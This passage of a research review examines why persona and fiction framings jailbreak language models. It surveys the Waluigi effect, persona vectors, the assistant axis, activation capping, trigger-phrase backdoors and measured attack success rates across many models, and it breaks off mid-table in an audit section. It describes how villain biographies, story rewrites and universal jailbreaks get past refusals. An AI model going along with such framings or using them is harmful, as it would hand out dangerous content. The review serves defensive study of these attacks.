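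The steady gain from each sentence is also doubtful for fiction. Well-behaved novelists write villains too, so a menacing line is weak evidence of an ill-behaved source, and the tenth such line may add little to the first nine. Suppose the first sentence doubles the odds of an ill-behaved source, and each later sentence adds half as much to the log-odds as the one before. However long the story, the odds then rise by less than a factor of four, so a probability that starts at 0.1% stays below 0.4%. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that the required prompt length follows a different rule if β shrinks as the prompt grows.

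The theorem also covers only the next sentence from a model with fixed weights and no separate filter to check that sentence, so it does not prove that anyone can jailbreak any deployed chatbot with a long enough story.

### The alignment paradox

The theories described so far treat safety training as incomplete. Nardo's post went further and argued that training a model to have a trait makes the opposite trait easier to bring out. Nardo named this the Waluigi effect, after Luigi's mischievous counterpart in Nintendo's games. Specifying a polite, honest and law-abiding character takes a great deal of information, but specifying the opposite character then takes very little more, because each trait only has to be reversed. Fiction also tends to pair heroes with villains who have the opposite traits, and texts that state a rule often go on to describe someone breaking it.

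Nardo added that the change should be hard to undo. A rude character can pretend to be polite, so a polite line does not rule one out, but a single rude line rules out a character who is always polite. The evidence was anecdotal and came mostly from conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot turned hostile and did not recover. A reply on LessWrong, *thoughts on the waluigi effect*, objected that the argument does not hold for every trait. If a trait is simple and the training data already contain both it and its opposite, strengthening the trait does not necessarily make the opposite easier to elicit.

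In their opinion article *The AI Alignment Paradox*, West and Aydin (2024) make a similar case. They argue that the more cleanly developers teach a model to separate good conduct from bad, the easier it may be for an adversary to reverse its behaviour along that dimension and leave everything else intact. They describe three ways to do this. An adversary with access to the model's internals can add a fixed quantity to its internal state before it answers. An adversary who can only enter text can use a persona. The third way is to let the model answer properly and have a second model rewrite the answer to suit other values, which is not a jailbreak, since the original model never misbehaves.

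For the persona case, West and Aydin rely on the mixture theorem. It implies that a long enough prompt can elicit any misbehaviour that remains in a model, so developers should try to remove it all. But as they get closer, they also make good and bad behaviour easier to tell apart, and the attacker exploits that distinction. Wolf and colleagues had found suggestive evidence of this. Their estimate of β, the evidence each sentence supplies, was about five times as large for the safety-trained Llama model as for its pretrained version. They conjectured that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer and easier to single out.

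In this model, the paradox holds only if training increases β by a larger factor than it increases the logarithm of 1/α. In the earlier example, with a prior of 0.001 and sentences that double the odds, the attacker needed ten sentences for an even chance. If training only lowers the prior to one in a million, the attacker needs 20. If it also makes β five times as large, each sentence multiplies the odds by 32, and four are enough. The estimates for Llama are too rough to show that β grows enough, and Wolf and colleagues note that pretrained models take little effort to provoke into bad behaviour. That counts against the strong claim that safety training leaves a model easier to misuse than before.

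Good evidence supports the premise that models represent bad conduct clearly. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a multiple-choice test of AI behaviour on which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned answer less than 1% of the time when told to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, and 99% of the time when told to indicate what a misaligned AI would choose. These two instructions resemble the paired form of evil-alignment framing. But identifying the bad answer in a test differs from helping someone commit a crime. Without the ability to identify bad conduct, a model could not recognise a harmful request inside a story and refuse it.

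The main reply to West and Aydin is that robustness also depends on the safeguards a developer builds. In an early example, the AIM jailbreak worked on GPT-4 but failed completely on Claude v1.3, and developers still differ widely in recent audits. An attacker may be able to reverse a model's clear internal distinction between good and bad, but the developer can also monitor it. A company that keeps its weights private prevents attackers from directly changing the model's internal state, and it can put a separate classifier between the model and the user.

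*Jailbreak Paradox* (Rao, Choudhury and Aditya, 2024) offers proofs that some models will always lack a perfect jailbreak detector and that a weaker model can never catch every jailbreak of a stronger one. In a small illustration with three attacks translated into Tamil, GPT-4o correctly classified all the replies of two weaker models but only one of its own three. Even if the proofs are sound, they rule out only perfect detection, and an imperfect filter can still stop most attacks. A filter can also check the finished scene for a real poison and a dose without working out which character the model was playing.

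## What measurements inside models show about personas

In the role-play account, a persona prompt changes which character the model is playing. Researchers can't tell from a transcript whether this is right, because a model might write the same harmful answer for other reasons. If they have access to the model's internal workings, they can look for the character in the numbers the model computes as it reads and writes. A pattern in these numbers that accompanies successful jailbreaks shows only a correlation, but if researchers change the pattern and the answers change too, they have evidence that the pattern is a cause.

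### Activations, directions and features

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space that usually has several thousand dimensions, and some directions in this space correspond to recognisable traits. To find a direction for evil, researchers can tell a model to be evil and record its activations while it answers some questions, then do the same after telling it to be kind. They then average each set of activations and subtract the kind average from the evil one to get a persona vector.

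The projection of an activation onto a vector measures how far the activation extends in the vector's direction. Suppose a toy model's activations have only two numbers per token and its evil vector is (0.6, 0.8). An activation of (5, 0) has a projection of 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3, and an activation of (5, 5) has a projection of 7. These measurements do not affect the model.

To steer a model, researchers add a multiple of a persona vector to its activations while it writes. In a two-dimensional toy model, adding twice the vector (0.6, 0.8) to the activations (5, 0) gives (6.2, 1.6) and raises their projection onto the vector from 3 to 5. In an example from *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), a model steered along an evil vector had to continue a text about a person who discovers a flaw in a system. The model turned the person into a villain who wanted to use the flaw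 to gain absolute power.

Steering can show that a vector influences behaviour, but not that the model normally relies on it. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) cites a mathematical proof that steering vectors are not identifiable, meaning roughly that the evidence cannot determine which vector is the true one.

Researchers must choose a trait before they can build a persona vector, but a sparse autoencoder doesn't require this choice. It is a second neural network that learns to rebuild each activation by adding up a few directions, called features, from a very large set. Researchers work out what each feature means afterwards, mostly by reading the texts in which it is most active.

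### OpenAI's "toxic persona" feature

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) examines why models fine-tuned on insecure code also start to misbehave in general, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code or on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Using an autoencoder with 2.1 million features, they picked out the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. They then steered the original model with each one and found the ten that controlled misbehaviour most strongly.

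The strongest of the ten is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it "toxic persona". When they added it to the original GPT-4o, the model answered innocent questions in the style of a comically evil character. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned copies reduced misbehaviour. This is causal evidence about models that fine-tuning had made worse, not about models under attack from a prompt. Some reasoning models that the team had rewarded for bad advice mentioned DAN, the jailbreak persona of 2022, in their written reasoning, which hints at a connection to jailbreaks.

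The evidence on jailbreaks is correlational. The researchers took 15,000 prompts from the collection by Shen and colleagues and 15,000 ordinary instructions from another dataset. A language model judged which prompts both asked for a rule-breaking persona and described it in detail. The researchers then used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the feature's peak activity identified these persona jailbreaks.

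The toxic persona feature separated persona jailbreaks from ordinary instructions with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen persona jailbreak scores higher on the feature than a randomly chosen prompt from the comparison group. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. For example, if three persona jailbreaks score 9, 7 and 4 and three ordinary prompts score 5, 2 and 1, the jailbreak scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

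Both figures depend on the comparison group. The ordinary instructions did not include requests for a murderer's monologue, so 0.96 doesn't show that the feature distinguishes an attacker from a novelist. It responds to unpleasant characters in ordinary text, so it may well respond to both. The "other jailbreaks" used for the 0.93 may have included many harmless prompts, which would make that comparison easier than the figure suggests. Wang and colleagues describe all 15,000 prompts from the collection as jailbreaks, but Shen and colleagues counted fewer than a tenth of theirs as jailbreaks.

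Wang and colleagues' examples of jailbreaks without a persona include requests for harmful advice framed as historical research or as a draft of a work of fiction. As a group, these jailbreaks activated the toxic persona feature less than jailbreaks with a persona did. Persona and story framings may therefore work differently inside the model, although the study gives no separate figure for fiction. Five of the ten steering features also relate to fiction or narration, including sarcasm in fiction and conflict in fan fiction. Adding any one of them made GPT-4o misbehave, so a story might affect the model's behaviour without activating the toxic persona feature much.

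### Role-play personas and story characters

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, compared personas and story characters directly. They collected 42,500 short passages from Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model from Google. The model either answered as its usual assistant self, answered as a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog, or wrote a story about a character with a strong emotion. They then used autoencoders to see which features were active in each case.

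The role-play personas kept many of the assistant's features. One feature, which makes the model validate the user's emotions, was active in at least 99.5% of the samples for the assistant and for every persona, including the dog. Story characters mostly lacked the features for the assistant's traits and identity, which, with one exception, were active in no more than 2.2% of story samples.

Role play and stories shared something the researchers call "immersive simulation mode". One of its features was active in 7.7% of ordinary answers, but in more than 90% of each persona's answers and in every story the model wrote on request. Suppressing this feature and a related one made Gemma sound like an assistant trying to portray a character, so the features help cause the immersed style.

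If refusal depends on the assistant's features, a story might weaken it more than a persona does. Danilov and colleagues used only harmless prompts, so their results can't confirm this. Some of the difference is also unsurprising, because a story has no user for the model to comfort. The anthrax test with Claude Sonnet 4.5 also suggests that caution in some models does not depend on the assistant being present.

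### Attacks on models trained to be evil

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, measured an "evil" direction during successful jailbreaks. They fine-tuned two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, on answers written in the voice of a malicious assistant. They then sent 100 harmful requests framed to suit this character, and counted a jailbreak as successful only if the answer gave usable help.

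The attacks succeeded on 76% of requests with the fine-tuned Llama and 81% with the fine-tuned Qwen, compared with 1% and 0% on the original models. The results therefore describe what happens when a prompt brings out a persona that someone has already trained into a model, and an attacker who can only type into a chatbot cannot do that training.

Su and colleagues measured the projection of Qwen's answers onto an evil persona vector. The projection was much higher for successful persona attacks than for direct harmful requests that failed. But the two groups differ in both prompt and result. One consists of a villain's instructions and the other of failed attempts, so the measurement may simply reflect what the model wrote. Comparing successful persona attacks with unsuccessful ones would be more informative. Su and colleagues describe their evidence from persona vectors as correlational.

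Researchers trained models, including a version of Qwen, to be evil only when a prompt contained a particular trigger phrase. Persona attacks on the Qwen model succeeded 95% of the time with the trigger, but without it the model refused 97% of harmful requests. A model can therefore carry a malicious persona that ordinary safety tests would miss.

### Being told to be evil and being trained into it

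Su and colleagues treat misconduct learned through fine-tuning and persona jailbreaks as two ways of bringing out the same underlying character. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) similarly proposes that persona vectors give access to behaviour already stored in a model's weights. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that models fine-tuned into misconduct have not switched to a general evil persona.

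Researchers compared three ways to make a model behave badly: fine-tuning it on insecure code, telling it in the system prompt to be evil, and putting eight examples of evil answers in the conversation. They gave each version 2,000 prompts taken from real conversations, and a language model scored the answers from 0 (benign) to 100 (deeply harmful). For each prompt, they also measured how far the original model's activations lay from the average for the insecure-code training data.

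The table shows the rank correlation between this distance and the evil score. A value near −1 means answers become less evil as prompts get further from the training data, and a value near 0 means distance makes no consistent difference.

| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Told to be evil | Shown eight evil examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.856 | −0.079 | +0.228 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.644 | −0.280 | −0.005 |
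| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.645 | −0.663 | +0.773 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.836 | +0.693 | +0.720 |
| Average correlation | −0.745 | −0.082 | +0.429 |
| Average evil score | 27.68 | 49.94 | 17.46 |

The fine-tuned models behaved worst on prompts that resembled their training data. Models prompted to be evil were nearly twice as evil on average, but how evil they were had no consistent relation to a prompt's distance from that data. The average correlation of −0.082 is misleading because it combines a strong negative correlation for Olmo with a strong positive one for Gemma. The prompted Olmo model followed the same pattern as the fine-tuned one.

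This comparison is good evidence that misconduct from fine-tuning depends on the training data, but weaker evidence that it has nothing in common with misconduct from prompting. A model that is only told to be evil was not trained on the insecure code, so there is little reason to expect its behaviour to depend on the distance from that code. The toxic persona feature could still be active in both cases, which the comparison did not test.

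Li and colleagues also tested the effect of removing directions from a version of Olmo fine-tuned on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing the direction associated with its misconduct lowered the rate to 1.30%. Removing instead the direction they had found in a version trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%. A direction that controls misconduct in one fine-tuned model can therefore have the opposite effect in another, even when both started as the same model. Researchers should be at least as careful about applying such directions to persona jailbreaks.

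### The assistant axis

Another approach measures how far a model has moved from its usual persona, regardless of which persona replaces it. In *The Assistant Axis*, researchers from Anthropic, its fellowship programme and elsewhere did this for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles and generated 1,200 answers per role. They averaged the activations for each role the model fully adopted, then subtracted the mean of these role averages from the average activation for the default assistant. The resulting direction is the assistant axis.

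The axis closely matches the main way the roles differ. Consultants and reviewers are near the assistant's end, and ghosts and bards are near the other. The axis also affects pretrained models that were never trained to be an assistant. When the researchers steered two of these towards the assistant's end, the models increasingly described themselves as people in helping professions, such as therapists and consultants. This fits the idea that developers build the assistant from characters the model learned in pretraining.

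The researchers gave the models a role and an innocuous question, followed by an unrelated harmful question. The further the first answer was from the assistant's end of the axis, the more often the model answered the harmful question. The correlations were between 0.39 and 0.52, so position on the axis accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers. The role itself also matters, since models playing a demon give more harmful answers than models playing an angel, although the two roles are about equally far from the assistant.

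In one conversation, a jailbreak cast Qwen as a broker of inside information, and its activations moved away from those typical of the assistant persona. Ordinary requests for explanations gradually brought them back. Qwen had consistently answered earlier unethical requests, but by then it refused a question about obtaining a fake passport in half of the repeated runs.

### Activation capping

The researchers also tested whether keeping a model near the assistant's end would stop persona jailbreaks. Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum projection onto the axis. If h is the activation, v the axis and τ the minimum, the rule is

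h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection. Suppose (0.6, 0.8) in the toy model is the assistant axis and the minimum is 5. An activation with a projection of 3 falls short by 2, so the rule adds twice the axis and brings it up to 5. An activation with a projection of 7 stays as it is. Ordinary steering would push both.

Without capping, persona jailbreaks produced harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without a persona. Applying capping to eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80 reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

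This is the best causal evidence that moving away from the assistant persona contributes to persona jailbreaks. It also suggests that something else contributes, because cutting a success rate of 65% to 88% by 60% leaves about 26% to 35%, still far above the rate for plain questions. The true benefit may be smaller, because the researchers tried many settings and chose the one that did best on these same tests.

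None of the four capability tests measured creative writing, the ability one would expect capping to harm. Requests for a particular authorial voice were among the messages that moved models away from the assistant's end, so a cap might also make villains in legitimate fiction less convincing. In the conversation about inside information, the capped Qwen still accepted the role but refused the harmful requests or suggested ethical alternatives. That might satisfy a novelist, but a single conversation is weak evidence.

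The minimum also depends on the language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, found a separate assistant axis for each of 31 languages in Qwen3-32B. Cosine similarity to the English axis (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated) ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili, while two separate measurements in English had a similarity of 0.969. In all 30 other languages, the model's ordinary state fell below the minimum set for English. Enforcing that minimum would therefore alter normal answers in those languages as well as jailbroken ones.

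Yoo and colleagues also steered the model while attacking it in nine languages with AIM, the Machiavelli persona from 2023. Without steering, the model gave clear, useful help with 51.1% of the harmful requests. Strong steering towards the assistant reduced this to 22.9%, and steering away raised it to 57.7%. The persona's effect on the axis seems to matter in languages other than English too, though the researchers relied on machine translation and an automated grader.

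### Restoring refusal at the start of the answer

Chowdhury and colleagues intervened on refusal itself instead of the persona. They had found that the models' internal difference between harmful and harmless requests faded. In role-play attacks that overcame a refusal, 75% to 80% of this difference remained at the request, but only 9% to 14% remained where the answer began. When the model still refused, 26% to 30% remained at that point. These figures are correlational and come from three small open models.

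The researchers then added the missing difference back just before the model started to write. In some settings the model refused every request it had previously answered, so activations at that point affect refusal. But the researchers had calculated the change from the same requests they tested it on. Related changes that they tried on new requests reduced harmful answers in some cases but could also make the models refuse harmless requests. One such change raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma.

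## Controlled experiments on persona and story framings

Researchers need only access to a chatbot to measure how much a framing increases compliance, whereas changing a model's internal state requires its weights. Ideally, only the framing differs from the baseline. In practice, researchers often reword the request to suit a character, add further messages or combine the story with other jailbreak techniques. Most published experiments therefore measure the combined effect of fiction and these other changes, rather than the effect of fiction alone.

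### Adding a villain step by step

In *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde*, Collu, Janssen-Groesbeek and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini-1.5-flash on 40 forbidden questions, ten each on physical harm, malware, hate speech and fraud. They asked the questions directly, then asked each model to play someone with an ordinary name, then someone whose name a model had suggested for a villain, and finally gave it a long biography of a villain suited to the type of question, such as a scammer for fraud. In the table, an answer counts as a success if it contained dangerous information, even with a warning.

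| Whom the model played | GPT-3.5-turbo, successes out of 40 | Gemini-1.5-flash, successes out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 0 |
| Someone with an ordinary name (two names tried) | 4 and 5 | 13 and 14 |
| Someone with a villain's name (four names tried) | 2 to 27 | 27 to 31 |
| A villain with a full biography | 38 | 40 |

Gemini answered about a third of the questions when it played a character with an ordinary name, so role play had some effect even without a villain. On GPT-3.5-turbo, two of the villains' names worked no better than the ordinary ones. One of those two villains' names included the title "Dr.", which the researchers think made the character seem trustworthy.

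The biography worked best, but it was not the only change. Each villain with a biography was tested on only the ten questions in their speciality, while the characters with only a name were tested on all 40. The biography conversations also ran over several messages in the style of the role play, because the models tended to break character when a request was too explicit. The last row therefore combines the effects of the biography, the matching of villain to question and the wording.

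The team later added newer models. For GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, a second copy of the model wrote the prompts and rephrased each question, and the researchers ran every question 20 times. They report success on 39 of the 40 questions for GPT-4o-mini and all 40 for GPT-4.1-mini, but these figures are inflated because a question counts as a success if any of its runs worked. They also discarded 113 of the 800 conversations with GPT-4o-mini because the second copy had refused to write the attack. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers, and its scores matched the researchers' own on 97 of 100.

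### What two successes out of two can show

For Gemini-2.5-flash and DeepSeek V3, Collu and colleagues tried only two questions and report success on "2 out of 2". That is a rate of 100%, but two questions are a very small sample. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit a result reasonably well, and the Wilson interval is a version suited to small samples. When all n attempts succeed, the 95% Wilson interval runs from

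n/(n + 1.96²)

to 100%. For two successes out of two, the lower end is 2/(2 + 3.84), or about 34%. An attack that worked on every question and one that worked on two in five would both fit this result. For 40 out of 40 the lower end is about 91%, and a researcher would need 35 successes in a row to get it above 90%.

The researchers ran each of the two questions 20 times on each model. Gemini gave dangerous information in 37 of its 40 first replies and DeepSeek in 35, so the attack worked fairly reliably on those two questions. But repeating a question reveals little about how the attack would work on other questions. The interval also assumes that the researchers picked the questions at random, so even 34% may be too high if the two they picked were unusually easy.

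### Fewer refusals without more harm

A persona can almost eliminate refusals without making a model much more harmful. In *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) started with descriptions of 35 characters from novels and films, leaving out the characters' names. Over 40 rounds, a language model merged and rewrote some of the descriptions, and the researchers kept the 35 that led to the fewest refusals. They then tested the best persona for each model on 520 plain harmful requests from the widely used AdvBench set.

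On GPT-4o-mini, the persona cut refusals from 98.7% to 1.3%, but harmful answers rose only from 4.8% to 5.0%, a difference of about one request. GPT-4o gave similar results. The winning personas were playful characters, not villains, and they often deflected requests with a joke. Asked to explain identity theft, one called the crime a "no-no" and suggested learning about password managers instead. The refusal classifier did not count such replies as refusals.

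GPT-4o-mini also classified the answers as harmful or harmless. When the researchers checked 50 answers it had labeled harmless, they disagreed with four of the labels. If the same share of its harmless labels on AdvBench were wrong, it missed about 40 harmful answers and found only 26. The experiment therefore can't rule out a modest effect on harm.

The researchers also selected personas for how often they produced harmful answers, which led to a cunning, power-hungry character. On 1,200 prompts that already contained jailbreaks, GPT-4o-mini gave harmful answers to 45.1% with this persona, 28.8% with the playful one and 22.5% with neither. This suggests that an evil persona can make a jailbreak more effective. But the grader's instructions covered offensive as well as dangerous content, so some of the increase may come from the character's menacing tone.

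Zhang and colleagues also tested the paired form of evil-alignment framing, in which the model gives both an "aligned" and an "unaligned" answer. On the plain requests, it raised the share of GPT-4o-mini's answers that were harmful from 4.8% to 10.2%. The classifier still counted 97.1% of the replies as refusals, probably because the "aligned" half usually contained one. The average harm score, on a 1-to-5 scale, rose only from 1.10 to 1.15.

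The playful personas had more effect when combined with other attacks. When the researchers added them to four existing attacks, harmful answers became more common in 15 of 16 comparisons, by 4 to 27 percentage points. The researchers suggest that the persona weakens refusal and the other attack then elicits the harmful content. However, in three of the four combinations on GPT-4o-mini, the share of harmful answers to the AdvBench requests rose by at least 20 points while the average harm score rose by no more than 0.05, so many of the additional harmful answers may have been only mildly harmful.

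All these tests put the persona in the system prompt, which chatbot users normally cannot edit. The personas varied in how well they transferred to other models. The one developed on GPT-4o-mini reduced GPT-4o's refusals of the AdvBench requests to 1.5%, but Llama-3.1-8B still refused 87.5% of them.

### Jailbroken answers that are no use

Many apparently successful jailbreaks give an attacker nothing useful. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a published claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic jailbroke GPT-4 43% of the time, but the answers they got were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

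Their grader, StrongREJECT, uses a language model to decide whether an answer is a refusal and to rate how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. It converts the two ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and calculates

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing)/2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model playing a poisoner makes some fairly convincing threats but names no poison. Ratings of 1 for specificity and 3 for being convincing become 0 and 0.5, so the score is 0.25.

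On 1,361 answers that people had also rated, checking for refusal phrases overstated success by an average of 0.48 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.01 for StrongREJECT. The researchers then used their grader to test 37 jailbreaks on 313 forbidden questions with GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B. Most jailbreaks scored well below the success rates reported in the papers that introduced them. A few did very well, and the best of these used one language model to write attacks on another.

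Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks also make models worse at answering, so they sent the same jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse. With Dolphin, a jailbreak could only change the quality of the answers. The jailbreaks that best overcame refusals in the other models tended to produce the worst answers from Dolphin, and they also tended to lower GPT-4o's score on 171 harmless exam questions. The 37 jailbreaks included translations and unusual encodings, which are harder to follow than a story, so fiction may reduce quality less than this pattern suggests. More capable models may also lose less quality.

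Even StrongREJECT's results can conflict with another grader's. In *ASCII Attack* (2026), a study of requests presented as art criticism, StrongREJECT counted one answer as a successful jailbreak, but Llama Guard 3 classified it as safe.

### Stories compared with other settings

Comparing a story with other settings of similar length and complexity can isolate the effect of fiction. *SequentialBreak* hides a harmful request among harmless tasks in a single message, presented as a game with several levels, a list of questions or an unfinished dialogue. The researchers wrote two versions of each format and tested them with 100 requests on six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. With GPT-4o as the grader, the average success rate was 88% for the game, 92% for the questions and 85% for the dialogue.

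The game was therefore no more effective than the question list. But the study has no condition without fiction, since the dialogues have characters and the published example of a question list concerns an invented criminal. In some cases, the arrangement of the message mattered much more than the setting. Moving the harmful request to a different place in the same game raised the success rate on Llama 3 from 2% to 80%. The researchers compared their attack only with other attacks, so their figures do not measure its uplift over plain requests.

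Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MMJailBench*, separated story from role more clearly. They put 272 harmful requests into six framings, combined each with different images and ways of presenting the text, and collected 16,320 answers from each of 16 models. GPT-5 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and a score of at least 4 counted as a success. Its scores closely matched those of human experts. The table shows the success rates for four of the framings on five models, along with the average for all 16 models.

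| Model | Fictional story | Structured form to complete | Academic analysis | System role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.9% | 50.9% | 35.0% | 3.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 59.4% | 21.0% | 59.5% | 40.3% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 52.5% | 74.2% | 66.4% | 3.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.0% | 32.1% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.4% | 8.8% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Average of 16 models | 64.4% | 60.0% | 57.3% | 23.0% |

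The story worked better than the system role, which asks the model to take on a specific identity, on 15 of the 16 models. This fits the idea that stories and personas work differently, though the study used only one template for each framing and its system role was not necessarily a villain. The story's lead over the other two framings was small, and the structured form did much better on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Some of the apparent effect of fiction may therefore come from giving the model any task it can complete only by supplying the harmful content. The study always used one of the framings, so it too has no plain-request baseline.

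Ntais (2025), in *Jailbreak Mimicry*, included a baseline of plain requests. He trained a small model, Mistral-7B, to rewrite harmful requests as tasks such as screenplays, novel excerpts and game designs, then tested it on 200 AdvBench requests held out from training. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B gave harmful answers to 1.5% of the plain requests and 81% of the rewritten ones, with a Wilson interval of 75.0% to 85.8%. When a model without this training did the rewriting, the rate was 12%. Evidently, putting a request in a story is not enough by itself, and how the story is written matters a great deal.

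The same rewritten requests succeeded 66.5% of the time on GPT-4, 79.5% on Llama 3 and 33.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ntais had selected the training examples because they worked on GPT-OSS-20B, which may partly explain the high success rate on that model. Some test requests may also have closely resembled training ones, because AdvBench is repetitive. Souly and colleagues counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among its 520. Some of the rewritten prompts were research scenarios rather than fiction. The paper says in one place that Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers and people checked them, and in another that people graded first and used Claude for doubtful cases.

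A high success rate is harder to interpret without a baseline. In *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 cyberpunk stories containing harmful material and asked 26 models to analyse them using a scheme from the study of folktales. Three language models graded the answers by majority vote, and people checked a sample. The success rate averaged 71.3%, ranging from about a third for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-Max. The team had predicted that the analysis task would make stories more effective than plain requests or ordinary fictional ones, but they compared their results with their earlier poetry attack instead, which had averaged 62%. The 71.3% therefore combines the effects of the story and the analysis task with harmful answers the models would have given anyway.

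### One combined attack on 23 models

The broadest comparison with and without a framing came from an accidental discovery. In 2025, a researcher was generating examples of misbehaving AI agents to train systems that detect them. With small changes, the prompt used to generate these examples also worked as a universal jailbreak, a fixed attack that works on most requests in a domain. The prompt combined a request for synthetic data with a persona and several other elements. The researcher withheld the full prompt and published results for 23 models from seven providers in 2026.

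The test used 179 requests about cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Each model received every request both on its own and inside the jailbreak. Where possible, the researcher ran both versions with the model's reasoning (the steps it writes out before answering) off or at a minimum, and again with it set to high. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers with the StrongREJECT rubric, and only a perfect score of 1 counted as a success. This threshold excludes vague or incomplete answers, but it can also count a partly useful answer as a failure.

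Without reasoning, the attack succeeded on all or nearly all requests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Kimi K2.5. It never succeeded on Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 5. No successes in 179 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2% (Wilson method), so this is strong evidence that these models resist this prompt, but not proof that they are immune to it. It also does not show how they would respond to a different story or to a user who kept revising the prompt.

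The framing seems to have made Opus 4.6 more cautious. It answered 15 of the plain requests, mostly describing the information as public knowledge, but gave no fully harmful answer inside the jailbreak. Part of the resistance may come from filters outside the model, since the service returned empty replies to about half of the requests to Opus and Sonnet. Haiku returned no empty replies and still resisted every attack, which suggests that its training was enough, although a filter could also return a refusal that looks like the model's. Audits of whole products test the model and its filters together.

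Reasoning usually lowered the attack success rate. The rate fell from 99.4% to 23.5% on Kimi K2.5 and from about 20% to zero on its successor, Kimi K3. Kimi K3 identified the prompt as a jailbreak in at least 86% of its written reasoning. On the 42 requests where Kimi K2.5 still complied, it reasoned about two and a half times as long as on the others, sometimes concluding that the information was already public. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) found a similar drop for attacks that ran over several messages, which succeeded on 97% of tasks with the standard Kimi K2 and 42% with its thinking mode.

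On Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, reasoning did nothing to stop the jailbreak and made the answers more harmful. The available summaries suggest the model accepted the framing immediately and used the extra reasoning to add detail. Reasoning helped Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the model still complied with 19 of 29 cyberattack requests, down from 26. Extra reasoning seems to protect a model only if the model uses it to question the prompt, which developers can train it to do.

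To find out which parts of the attack mattered, the researcher removed its six components one at a time and retested some of the models without reasoning. Removing the most important component lowered the success rate by 98 percentage points on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but by only 49 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the rest of the prompt still worked 47% of the time. Removing another component made no difference on any of the models tested. Each of the other four made a difference on at least one model, but their order of importance varied.

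The published results identify the components only by number, so readers cannot tell how much the synthetic-data framing or the persona contributed. Even if the components were named, removing one at a time would not measure what each does alone. Suppose an attack works only when a persona and a claim of authority are both present. Removing either one would reduce the success rate from 100% to zero, although neither works by itself. If either were sufficient, removing just one would change nothing, and neither would appear to have an effect. To measure the effect of fiction, researchers would also need to test the plain request with only the fictional element added.

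## Security audits of deployed models

A framing that works on a model alone may fail on the service people use, because companies also filter users' messages and the model's answers. Some auditors attack models through the companies' services, with these filters switched on. Their results differ greatly between companies, and few auditors report role play separately from other techniques.

### FAR.AI's audit of July 2026

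FAR.AI built 1,500 attacks by combining techniques from its list of 67. A program chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and one experienced attacker chose the other 500. Timm and colleagues then tested the attacks on 360 requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive and cyber attacks. Half of the requests are for specific technical information, with no stated purpose, and the other half are openly malicious. The researchers sent the requests through each company's API, the interface that other software uses to reach a model.

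Running every combination on every request would have taken too many resources, so the researchers eliminated weak combinations in stages. In each domain, a combination had to succeed on at least four of eight requests, then on at least half of a new set of 24, and finally on at least 75% of all 72. A combination that passed the last test in any domain counted as a universal jailbreak.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert choices |
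|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 |
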